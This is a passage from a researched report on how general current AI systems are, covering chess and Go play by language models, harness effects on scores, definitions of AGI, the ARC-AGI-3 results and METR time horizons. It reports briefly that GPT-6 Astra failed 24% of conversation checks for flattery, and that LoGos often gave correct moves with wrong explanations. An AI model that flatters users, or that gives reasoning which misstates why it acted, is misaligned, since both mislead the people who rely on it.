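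| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100, which imitates human amateurs | 1628 (fixed) | – | 537 |
| o3 (2025) | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| Random moves | 400 (fixed) | – | 2,003 |
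| GPT-4 (2023) | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

The leaderboard converts 2243 to roughly 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. The rating is based on only 13 games, so the true figure could be 200 points higher or lower. Eubos's results also give some reason to think the top ratings are too high. It won 63 of its 64 games and drew the other. By the Elo formula, opponents rated 2000 should have scored about 7 points against it instead of half a point. Eubos may have played many weaker models, but the leaderboard's maintainer added it to measure the strongest ones. The maintainer also expects language models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

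Models have still improved since 2025. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) ran more than 800 games with 13 models and found that none could beat Maia-1100, which plays at about the level of an average Lichess user. Twenty model settings now rank above Maia-1100 on the leaderboard.

One of the twenty is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model without a reasoning stage. It ranks above o3 and above GPT-5, which is rated 1085 at its medium setting. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's play to patterns memorised from written game records. Models that are much better at mathematics and programming have been worse at chess, so chess strength did not simply rise with general ability.

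GPT-4's rating, far below that of random moves, is mostly a result of the rules on illegal moves. A model that makes an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. GPT-4's first attempt was legal 86.9% of the time. If its second attempts were no better, it would forfeit on a given turn with a probability of 0.131², or about 1.7%, and its chance of getting through 40 moves would be

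(1 − 0.017)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.50

so it would forfeit about half its games, however good its legal moves were. A random player that chooses only from legal moves never has this problem.

### Why one model can have two ratings

*LLM CHESS* rates o3 at 758, and the leaderboard rates it at 1334. Part of the difference comes from the rating scales, because Chess.com and Lichess have separate pools of players. The opponents also differ, and the lower rating is for o3's low reasoning setting. The rest probably comes from the harness, the software around a model in a test, which supplies its input, memory, tools and retries. The leaderboard's harness gives a model the position in two forms, along with the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. In *LLM CHESS* a model has to ask for the board and receives no history.

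Kolasani and colleagues measured the effect of such choices by changing one at a time in games against the random player. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73.3% of the possible points in the standard test and 96.7% when the harness supplied the board and legal moves automatically, so the model only had to choose a move. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's from 73.3% to 86.7%. Each score comes from only 30 games, so small differences mean little, but a change of 20 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

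Comparing a language model with Stockfish requires ratings from the same pool of players. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives ratings for both from games against other programs on Lichess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was rated 1755, and Stockfish 16, with 1.5 seconds per move, was rated 2940. At a gap of 1,185 points, the language model would score about one point in 900 games against Stockfish.

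Gemini 4 Carbon is 600 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on the leaderboard. If that lead held on the other scale, Gemini would be 585 points behind Stockfish and score about 3 points in 100 games against it. This estimate is rough because it combines ratings from two pools. It probably overstates Gemini's result, since Stockfish 16 dates from 2023 and would be stronger with more than 1.5 seconds.

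### Puzzles with one right move

*Chess Puzzles*, from the research institute Epoch AI, tests models on single moves instead of whole games. Epoch AI generated 100 positions from computer games that began with six random moves by each side, so the positions do not appear in any other source. Each position has a single best move, according to Stockfish. When the test came out in December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the positions.

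Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, without a time limit. Two of them, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, got 75%. The other three, one of whom was rated 2265, got 50%, 47% and 40%. Four players reported their average time per puzzle, which ranged from 2 to 7 minutes. Twenty puzzles are too few to measure one person well, since a player who gets 15 right might have a true success rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The sample was also slightly harder than the full set. Even so, club players did at least as well as the best models of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated nearly 300 points above the best model of that December on the leaderboard, so the earlier models' 40% is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

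The harness affected scores here too. In October 2026 an outside audit found that Claude, in several settings, often used up its token allowance without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. Epoch AI's second version prompts a model to continue if the software cuts off its reply, and asks for an immediate move when the allowance runs out.

### Tracking the board and searching

A model playing from a list of moves has to work out where every piece now stands. One mistake about a captured knight can make every later calculation useless. A chess engine doesn't have this problem, because ordinary code updates its board exactly.

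In *CHESSQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) include tasks in which a model receives a position and up to 15 moves and must write out the resulting position. They found persistent weaknesses in every category of their test, including basic rules and board tracking. Reasoning models are much better at reading a board in front of them. Liu and colleagues found that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could almost always name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. Keeping the board correct while considering moves not yet played is probably harder.

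The clearest evidence that tracking the board matters comes from Go. Ma, Li and colleagues (*Mixing Expert Knowledge*, 2026) trained a language model to choose moves from a numbered list of all earlier moves. Its accuracy fell as the list grew. When they also gave it the current board as a 19-by-19 grid of numbers (1 for a black stone, −1 for a white stone and 0 for an empty point), it stayed accurate beyond 200 moves.

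A chess engine needs search as well as a correct board to play at its best. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, was rated 2292 when it played the move its policy network ranked highest, and 2858 when it ran 400 simulations per move.

A language model can search only by writing out possible continuations, one token at a time. In one set of unfamiliar positions, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort averaged up to 17,000 tokens per move. If each continuation took 50 tokens, it could write out about 340 per move, while conventional engines can examine millions of positions.

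This written search still helps. Kolasani and colleagues define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which has no reasoning stage, blundered on 31.3% of its moves, while o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at its low reasoning setting and 4.2% at its medium one. Even a 4.2% rate means one or two blunders over 40 moves, and a strong engine needs only one to win. More reasoning does not guarantee better play, however. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at its low setting and 378 at its high one, although the intervals overlap.

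### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model may play a standard opening well because it has read thousands of games that began the same way. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate this memory from the ability to work out new positions. They made three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, each side made ten random legal moves from the starting position, and the researchers discarded any position found in the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

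Stockfish measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. The table gives results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| | Known openings | After random moves | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
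| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Both models nearly always follow the rules in known openings, but break them more than half the time when the pieces stand on random squares. A bishop moves the same way in all three sets of positions, so a player who had learned its movement as a rule should still follow it on an unfamiliar board. Pleiss and colleagues consider this result their strongest evidence of poor generalisation.

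The evidence on move quality is weaker, because the strange positions may also be harder. Leela Chess Zero never made an illegal move, but its average loss varied between 4 and 54 centipawns across the three sets. Some of the models' illegal moves were notation errors, and 14.4% of Claude's answers did not have the form of a chess move. Notation does not explain the whole rise in illegal moves, because the researchers found the same pattern when they read the moves from a second notation that the models also had to supply. Random positions may contain more checks and pins than normal ones, which would make legal moves harder to find, and there was no human comparison.

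Reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it. At medium effort, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 centipawns per move in known openings, about the level of an advanced player. When the pieces were placed on random squares, it lost 299 per move, about the value of a knight or bishop, despite using roughly five times as many tokens.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning in current models mainly makes better use of what they remember. This goes beyond their data, because reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss on the random squares by 65%, and the most recent models in the study date from February 2026. A safer conclusion is that a model's strength in ordinary games is a poor guide to how it will play in positions unlike those games. KataGo had similar trouble with large rings of stones, but an opponent had to lead it into unfamiliar positions deliberately, whereas ten random moves are enough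 to put a language model in one.

### A language model's network trained on chess alone

The type of network behind language models may still be suited to chess. Ruoss and colleagues trained such a network, a transformer with 270 million weights, only on chess positions. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion examples, which one copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce.

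The network receives a position and one possible move, and predicts which of 128 ranges the chance of winning falls into. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. It does not look at the opponent's replies. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

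The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ratings against people and programs are separate, and programs may be better than people at punishing occasional tactical mistakes. In the researchers' own tournament, the network was rated 636 points below Stockfish, which had 1.5 seconds per move. By the Elo formula, it would score between 2 and 3 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

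A player without search also has trouble finishing a won game. If ten moves all have an estimated winning chance of nearly 100%, the estimates don't show which one leads to checkmate, and the player may keep making moves without getting closer to it. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to break the tie when the top five moves were all above 99%, so their player depended on an engine during play as well as in training.

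In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues removed this dependence during play and added search. Their model has 2.7 billion weights and uses the architecture of Gemini, but its training text consisted only of games of chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting pieces, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, it writes out the next position, the legal moves and the value of each. This output provides what a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaGo's needs, so the search can run without separate code for the rules. If the output is malformed, the search gives that branch a value of minus infinity and avoids it.

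With this search, the program played chess at grandmaster level while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, compared with about 10,000 simulations for AlphaZero. The team also trained the model to write the search tree as text within a single reply. In one example, the model preferred the wrong move without search, but found the only winning move when it wrote out the search. The model's play improved steadily as the researchers allowed it a larger tree.

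Both systems close much of the gap with Stockfish, but they are specialists. Neither Ruoss and colleagues' network nor Schultz and colleagues' model can answer a question in English, although the latter plays four games. Their results show that the architecture can support strong play if it is trained on enough examples labelled by an engine.

### Teaching Go to a general-purpose model

Ma and colleagues tried to teach a general-purpose model to play Go while keeping its other abilities. They started from the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They used KataGo to analyse 10 million positions from human games, and a template to turn each analysis into text giving the player to move, descriptions of a few continuations and a choice among them. They mixed this text with 100,000 human commentaries on Go and with worked reasoning in mathematics and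 programming.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and chose a move, and the training program rewarded it according to KataGo's ranking of the move. The reward was up to 1 for KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for its second or third, up to 0.6 for the rest of its top ten, and 0.1 for any other move in the right format. Part of the reward depended on how accurately the model estimated the chance of winning.

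The larger model, LoGos, chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of 1,000 test positions, compared with 87.8% for a KataGo network that imitates top amateurs and professionals and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LoGos also scored 96.5% on a mathematics test, against 95.2% for the ordinary version of Qwen2.5, so learning Go had not damaged its mathematical ability.

Both kinds of training were necessary. When the team applied reinforcement learning to general-purpose models without first teaching them Go, none reached the 67.4% scored by a network that imitates beginners. A model first trained to give only the next move, without the analysis, stayed below 50% even after reinforcement learning.

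This test isn't enough to show that LoGos plays like a professional. The measure is lenient, because KataGo can list as many as ten candidate moves, and even a program imitating a beginner finds one of them two-thirds of the time. A Go player makes about 75 moves in a typical game, and a single terrible move can lose it.

LoGos was also better at choosing moves than at explaining them. Strong amateurs reviewed 226 of its answers and judged the move correct in 96.5%, but the explanation correct in about 55%. In 37 cases, LoGos gave a good move with a wrong explanation. Its written reasoning is therefore an unreliable account of why a move is good, even though training with it improved the moves.

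### Models that write game-playing programs

A language model can also contribute to strong play without choosing any moves. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had language models write search programs in C++. Some of the code controls the search and has to work for every game. The rest is specific to one game and uses its rules to estimate which moves are promising and who is ahead. A language model proposes a change to a program, the system compiles the new version and plays test games with it, and the better programs become the starting point for further changes.

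A poor search can look good if it comes with an excellent estimate of who is ahead. To separate the two, the researchers compared each new search with a standard one that used the same estimates. They measured its gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (new result − standard result) / (best possible result − standard result)

Suppose results run from −1 to 1. If the standard search averages 0.2 and the new one 0.6, the gain is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 0.5. Dividing by the possible gain puts easy and difficult games on the same scale.

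The training games included poker, where a search must guess the hidden cards. For such games, the language model also writes code that deals possible hands consistent with what the player has seen, and automatic checks reject code that uses the opponent's real cards. Li and colleagues compared the resulting searches with 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search in more than 400 games and simulated environments, including some not used in training. The search they chose as their example, from the most consistent of several runs, ranked first in all four groups of tests. A typical run would do somewhat worse, though the others also ranked near the top. The 15 rivals are general methods and are much easier to beat than Stockfish is at chess.

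### Does calling an engine count as skill?

A language model with access to a computer could send each position to Stockfish and repeat the answer. Hassabis expects general AI to use narrow systems in this way. The combined system would play as well as Stockfish, and a user who only wants the best move would be right to judge it by its results. But those results would provide almost no evidence of how well the language model reasons.

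We cannot judge a system's skill only by what happens inside its neural network. AlphaGo's search is ordinary code written by engineers, and AlphaGo would have been a far weaker player without it, but hardly anyone would deny that the skill was AlphaGo's. A language model in *LLM CHESS* also gets help from ordinary code when it requests a list of legal moves.

A better test is to replace the model with something trivial and see how much strength the system loses. AlphaGo's search would lose much of its strength without the neural networks. The same is true of the tree search that Schultz and colleagues built around their model. But if a language model sends positions to Stockfish, a ten-line script could replace it and the moves would stay the same. By this test, the chess skill belongs to Stockfish. The model contributes a different useful skill, which voice assistants often lack: it recognises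 that it needs an engine and passes on the position correctly.

The programs in Li and colleagues' work are a different case, because the language model writes them but is not used during play. Its role is like that of Deep Blue's engineers, who could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. We credit the engineers with building a strong player, which takes knowledge of search and programming but not grandmaster strength.

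Being able to write and test a search program is also a more general skill than calling an engine. If a user invents a version of chess in which pawns can move backwards, Stockfish is no longer any help, and a model that can only call Stockfish has to fall back on its own play. A model that can write and test a search program could build a new engine from the changed rules.

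## How general are the strongest systems, and how is that measured?

A model that plays chess like a club player but can also write an engine for a game nobody has played is hard to classify as narrow or general. The levels table of Morris and colleagues doesn't resolve this because it doesn't specify which tasks to include. Three other proposals define general intelligence as a number, but they use different tasks, so they can rank the same systems differently.

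### Reward in every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious definition. Their environments include anything that takes a system's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a board game. A system's universal intelligence is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce. V(μ) is the total reward the system can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit program. A system that earns rewards only at Go gets a very low score, because Go is one environment among infinitely many.

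Nobody can calculate this number, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. K also depends on the programming language. If one language has a built-in command for chess and another needs 20 more bits to describe the game, chess counts about a million times as much under the first.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects to any definition of AGI that does not state how often each kind of task occurs. Suppose a system completes 95% of office tasks and 40% of household tasks. If nine tasks in ten are office tasks, its average is 89.5%, but if the two kinds are equally common, it is 67.5%. On this view, the claim that a system is generally intelligent is undefined rather than false unless the mix of tasks is specified. Legg and Hutter do specify a mix, but they give more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe, which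 has little to do with what people need done.

Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the level a system reaches on nearly all tasks. A system that scores 1.0 on 90 tasks and 0.2 on the other 10 averages 0.92, but the highest level it reaches on at least 95% of tasks is 0.2. For a system with uneven scores, the stricter measure is often more useful, because a user cannot always tell in advance which tasks the system will do badly.

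### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests described below, rejected skill as the thing to measure. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages, over a range of tasks, a ratio of roughly this form:

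difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took 4.9 million games. If intelligence is defined as how efficiently one learns a skill, a person who reached the same level after 10,000 games would be equally skilled but far more intelligent.

The denominator is the weak point because it is hard to measure how much prior knowledge a language model brings to a puzzle after training on much of the internet, or how much a person brings after millions of years of evolution and a childhood. The definition also gives no credit for knowledge itself, even though a hospital would rather have a system that already knows medicine than one that could learn it quickly.

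### A test battery made for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tasks cover ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that groups human abilities by how scores on many different tests vary together. Each domain is worth 10 points, and 100 points would be AGI.

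| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The questions on storing memories are ones most people could answer, such as what yesterday's conversation was about or how a film they saw last weekend ended. Both models scored zero on these questions and also earned none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts, which count towards memory retrieval.

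The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Take a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in storing memories. Its arithmetic mean is 90%, which sounds close to AGI. Its geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, is 0, because one factor is 0. If its memory score rises from 0 to just 1%, the geometric mean jumps to

(1⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 0.63

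or 63%. The arithmetic mean hides a disabling weakness, while the geometric mean overreacts to the difference between none and almost none. It would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0 and miss the large improvement between them.

The equal weights are another choice, and different weights would give a different total. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so two assessors could score the same model differently. More fundamentally, psychologists developed these tests for people. A person who can repeat a long list of digits backwards often does well at other mental tasks, but a ten-line program can repeat the digits without being able to do those other tasks.

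### One general ability, or several?

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common element g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics.

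He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. After rescaling, each of the five benchmarks had a variance of 1, so the total variance was 5. The first component accounted for 4.5 of this, or 90%, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people.

This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. He also reports that on four benchmarks it fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The 64% figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change, so the "fall" in his title is a conjecture.

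Krakauer also finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative after he removes the general factor, and he takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation. Much of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic of removing that factor. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model that scores higher than expected on one benchmark must score lower than expected on another. This alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

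A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so even a strong one would not show that models are general. A test that every model fails shows no differences, so the analysis would not reveal a shared weakness such as storing memories, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0. The factor's strength also depends on the choice of benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct outranks GPT-5 at chess, so including chess would probably weaken the factor.

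In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that assesses ten faculties without reducing them to a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues do not score some of these separately, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty and giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

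Far fewer than half of people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would do so. They are related, so the actual share is higher. The framework has not yet settled anything about current models, because Burnell and colleagues present only three hypothetical profiles and say that good tests are missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

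### From coloured grids to games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are the main attempt to put Chollet's definition into practice. Each puzzle in the first test, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers do not help. The puzzles rely only on ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects and symmetry.

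In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on a similar hidden set in late 2024. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raised the question of whether o3 had become intelligent or the test was a poor measure of intelligence. A harder version followed in March 2025, with puzzles that took people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

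ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, suspects that some of this progress came from training on very similar puzzles. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, even though the foundation's prompt presented the grids as numbers and didn't name the test or any colours. The puzzles use those colours for those numbers, so the model had evidently seen them before.

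ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which a language model receives as text. The player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan a way to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

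The score measures how few actions a player needs, since a player who understands the rules wastes fewer of them. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system used. Beating the baseline earns at most a small bonus. Later levels count more: in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a system completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

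(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 0.11

or 11%, although it finished three levels out of five. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count.

The table shows how quickly scores rose on the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Date of result | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | spring 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
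| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Astra's replays give some idea of how it learns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. In a separate test where it had access to a computer, Astra wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for fighting and for predicting patrols.

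### What the human comparison means

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible because people who gave up on a level scored nothing for it. The hidden games are harder for both people and models, so Astra's 62.7% is probably above the average tester's score.

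With the Provider Adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's April paper instead uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the higher of the middle two when the number of finishers is even. The new baseline is easier to beat, which may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% in the launch reports to 0.50% in the table, but a change of this kind could not explain the later rise to 62.7%.

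Astra cost much more per game than people were paid. Its Standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and its best Provider Adapter run cost about $342 per game. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a learner needs, so the expense does not count against Astra's score, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to use such a system.

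### The dispute over 99.9%

The two Astra results come from the same model in different harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. In July OpenAI explained that this harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it.

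OpenAI argues that these are its normal settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, and that it trains its models to work this way. Turning both settings on raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth. On this view, the Standard harness mainly tests how well a model performs despite forgetting. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test with a score of 99.9%.

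ARC Prize replied in July that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. Since Astra, however, it has reported results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, because they measure different things. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further, attributing the score to the harness. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning stage, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

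The harness clearly matters, but that headline overstates its effect. ARC Prize originally worried about harnesses that contain strategies for particular games. With one such harness, built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about any game and only preserves what the model has worked out. Sol also had retained reasoning and summaries but scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so the software alone cannot explain Astra's result. The 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra as OpenAI sells it, but many news reports unfairly compared it with Sol's 7.8%. The figure comparable with Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%.

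Burnell and colleagues would accept the higher figure, since they recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge a drawback, that a person would then count as more intelligent when using a calculator. Harness results that nobody else has checked deserve less weight, such as the 99.95% that Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims for Claude Opus 5. A high score on the public games proves little, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

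### Is Astra AGI?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but does not claim that Astra meets this definition. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and most take a person only a few minutes. A perfect score shows efficient learning in games like these, but the definition covers far more skills.

Gary Marcus, who criticised Google's Duplex in 2018, later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others. *A Definition of AGI* sets a much broader standard than ARC-AGI-3, which mainly tests two of the paper's ten domains, reasoning about new problems and working memory. Those two domains are worth 20 points out of 100, so a system could score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's games and still fall far short of AGI. Marcus's complaint that Google had picked easy tasks for Duplex applies less to these games, because ARC Prize designed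 them to be hard for AI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined a broader claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It found that the claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on psychological tests or learning efficiency. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on the second ARC-AGI test reached 24%. The finding on learning efficiency should now be re-examined, because Astra has passed the hardest test that Chollet's approach had produced. Astra's result does not change the finding on psychological tests, because success in any number of games cannot make up for a missing domain.

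### Where the profile is still uneven

Results for Astra from late 2026 vary widely between tasks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The last two rows repeat results from earlier sections.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98%, according to OpenAI |
| Learning unfamiliar games, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Learning unfamiliar games, Standard harness | 62.7% |
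| Chess | rated 1996, about 360 points below a modest engine |
| Avoiding flattery, human-like speech and other undesirable behaviour in conversation | failed 24.0% of checks |

These scales are not directly comparable, but few people who can solve research problems in mathematics would struggle to stop flattering someone. Other general-purpose models have similar gaps, for example on arithmetic problems spread over several messages and on spoken requests.

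One explanation for this pattern, from ARC Prize's paper, is that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and a program can check the answers exactly. That fits mathematics, which meets both conditions, and flattery, which no program can check exactly. Chess seems to be an exception, since it has millions of recorded games and a perfect check on every result. ARC Prize adds that developers will invest first where they expect a return, and a chess-playing chatbot earns little when Stockfish is free. LoGos, the language model that learned Go from KataGo's analysis, suggests that developers could fill such a gap if they wanted to.

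Memory is harder to repair this way. Astra lost 37 points when it had to choose its own notes, so even the strongest model depends on software to keep track of what it has learned. That software saves text from the current session but does not change the model's weights. Each game in ARC-AGI-3 is also new to the player, so a perfect score does not show whether a system would remember the rules a week later. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on that kind of question.

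## What evidence is there on when more general systems will arrive?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match people across most kinds of work. Some extend trends in test results, some ask experts, and others model how AI might speed up its own development. Their dates depend on what they mean by a general system and on whether they expect progress on tasks that software can grade to carry over to tasks it cannot.

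### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

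METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the chance at a 4-hour task is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. The model's 80% horizon is then four hours.

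A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chances on a particular 16-hour task can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

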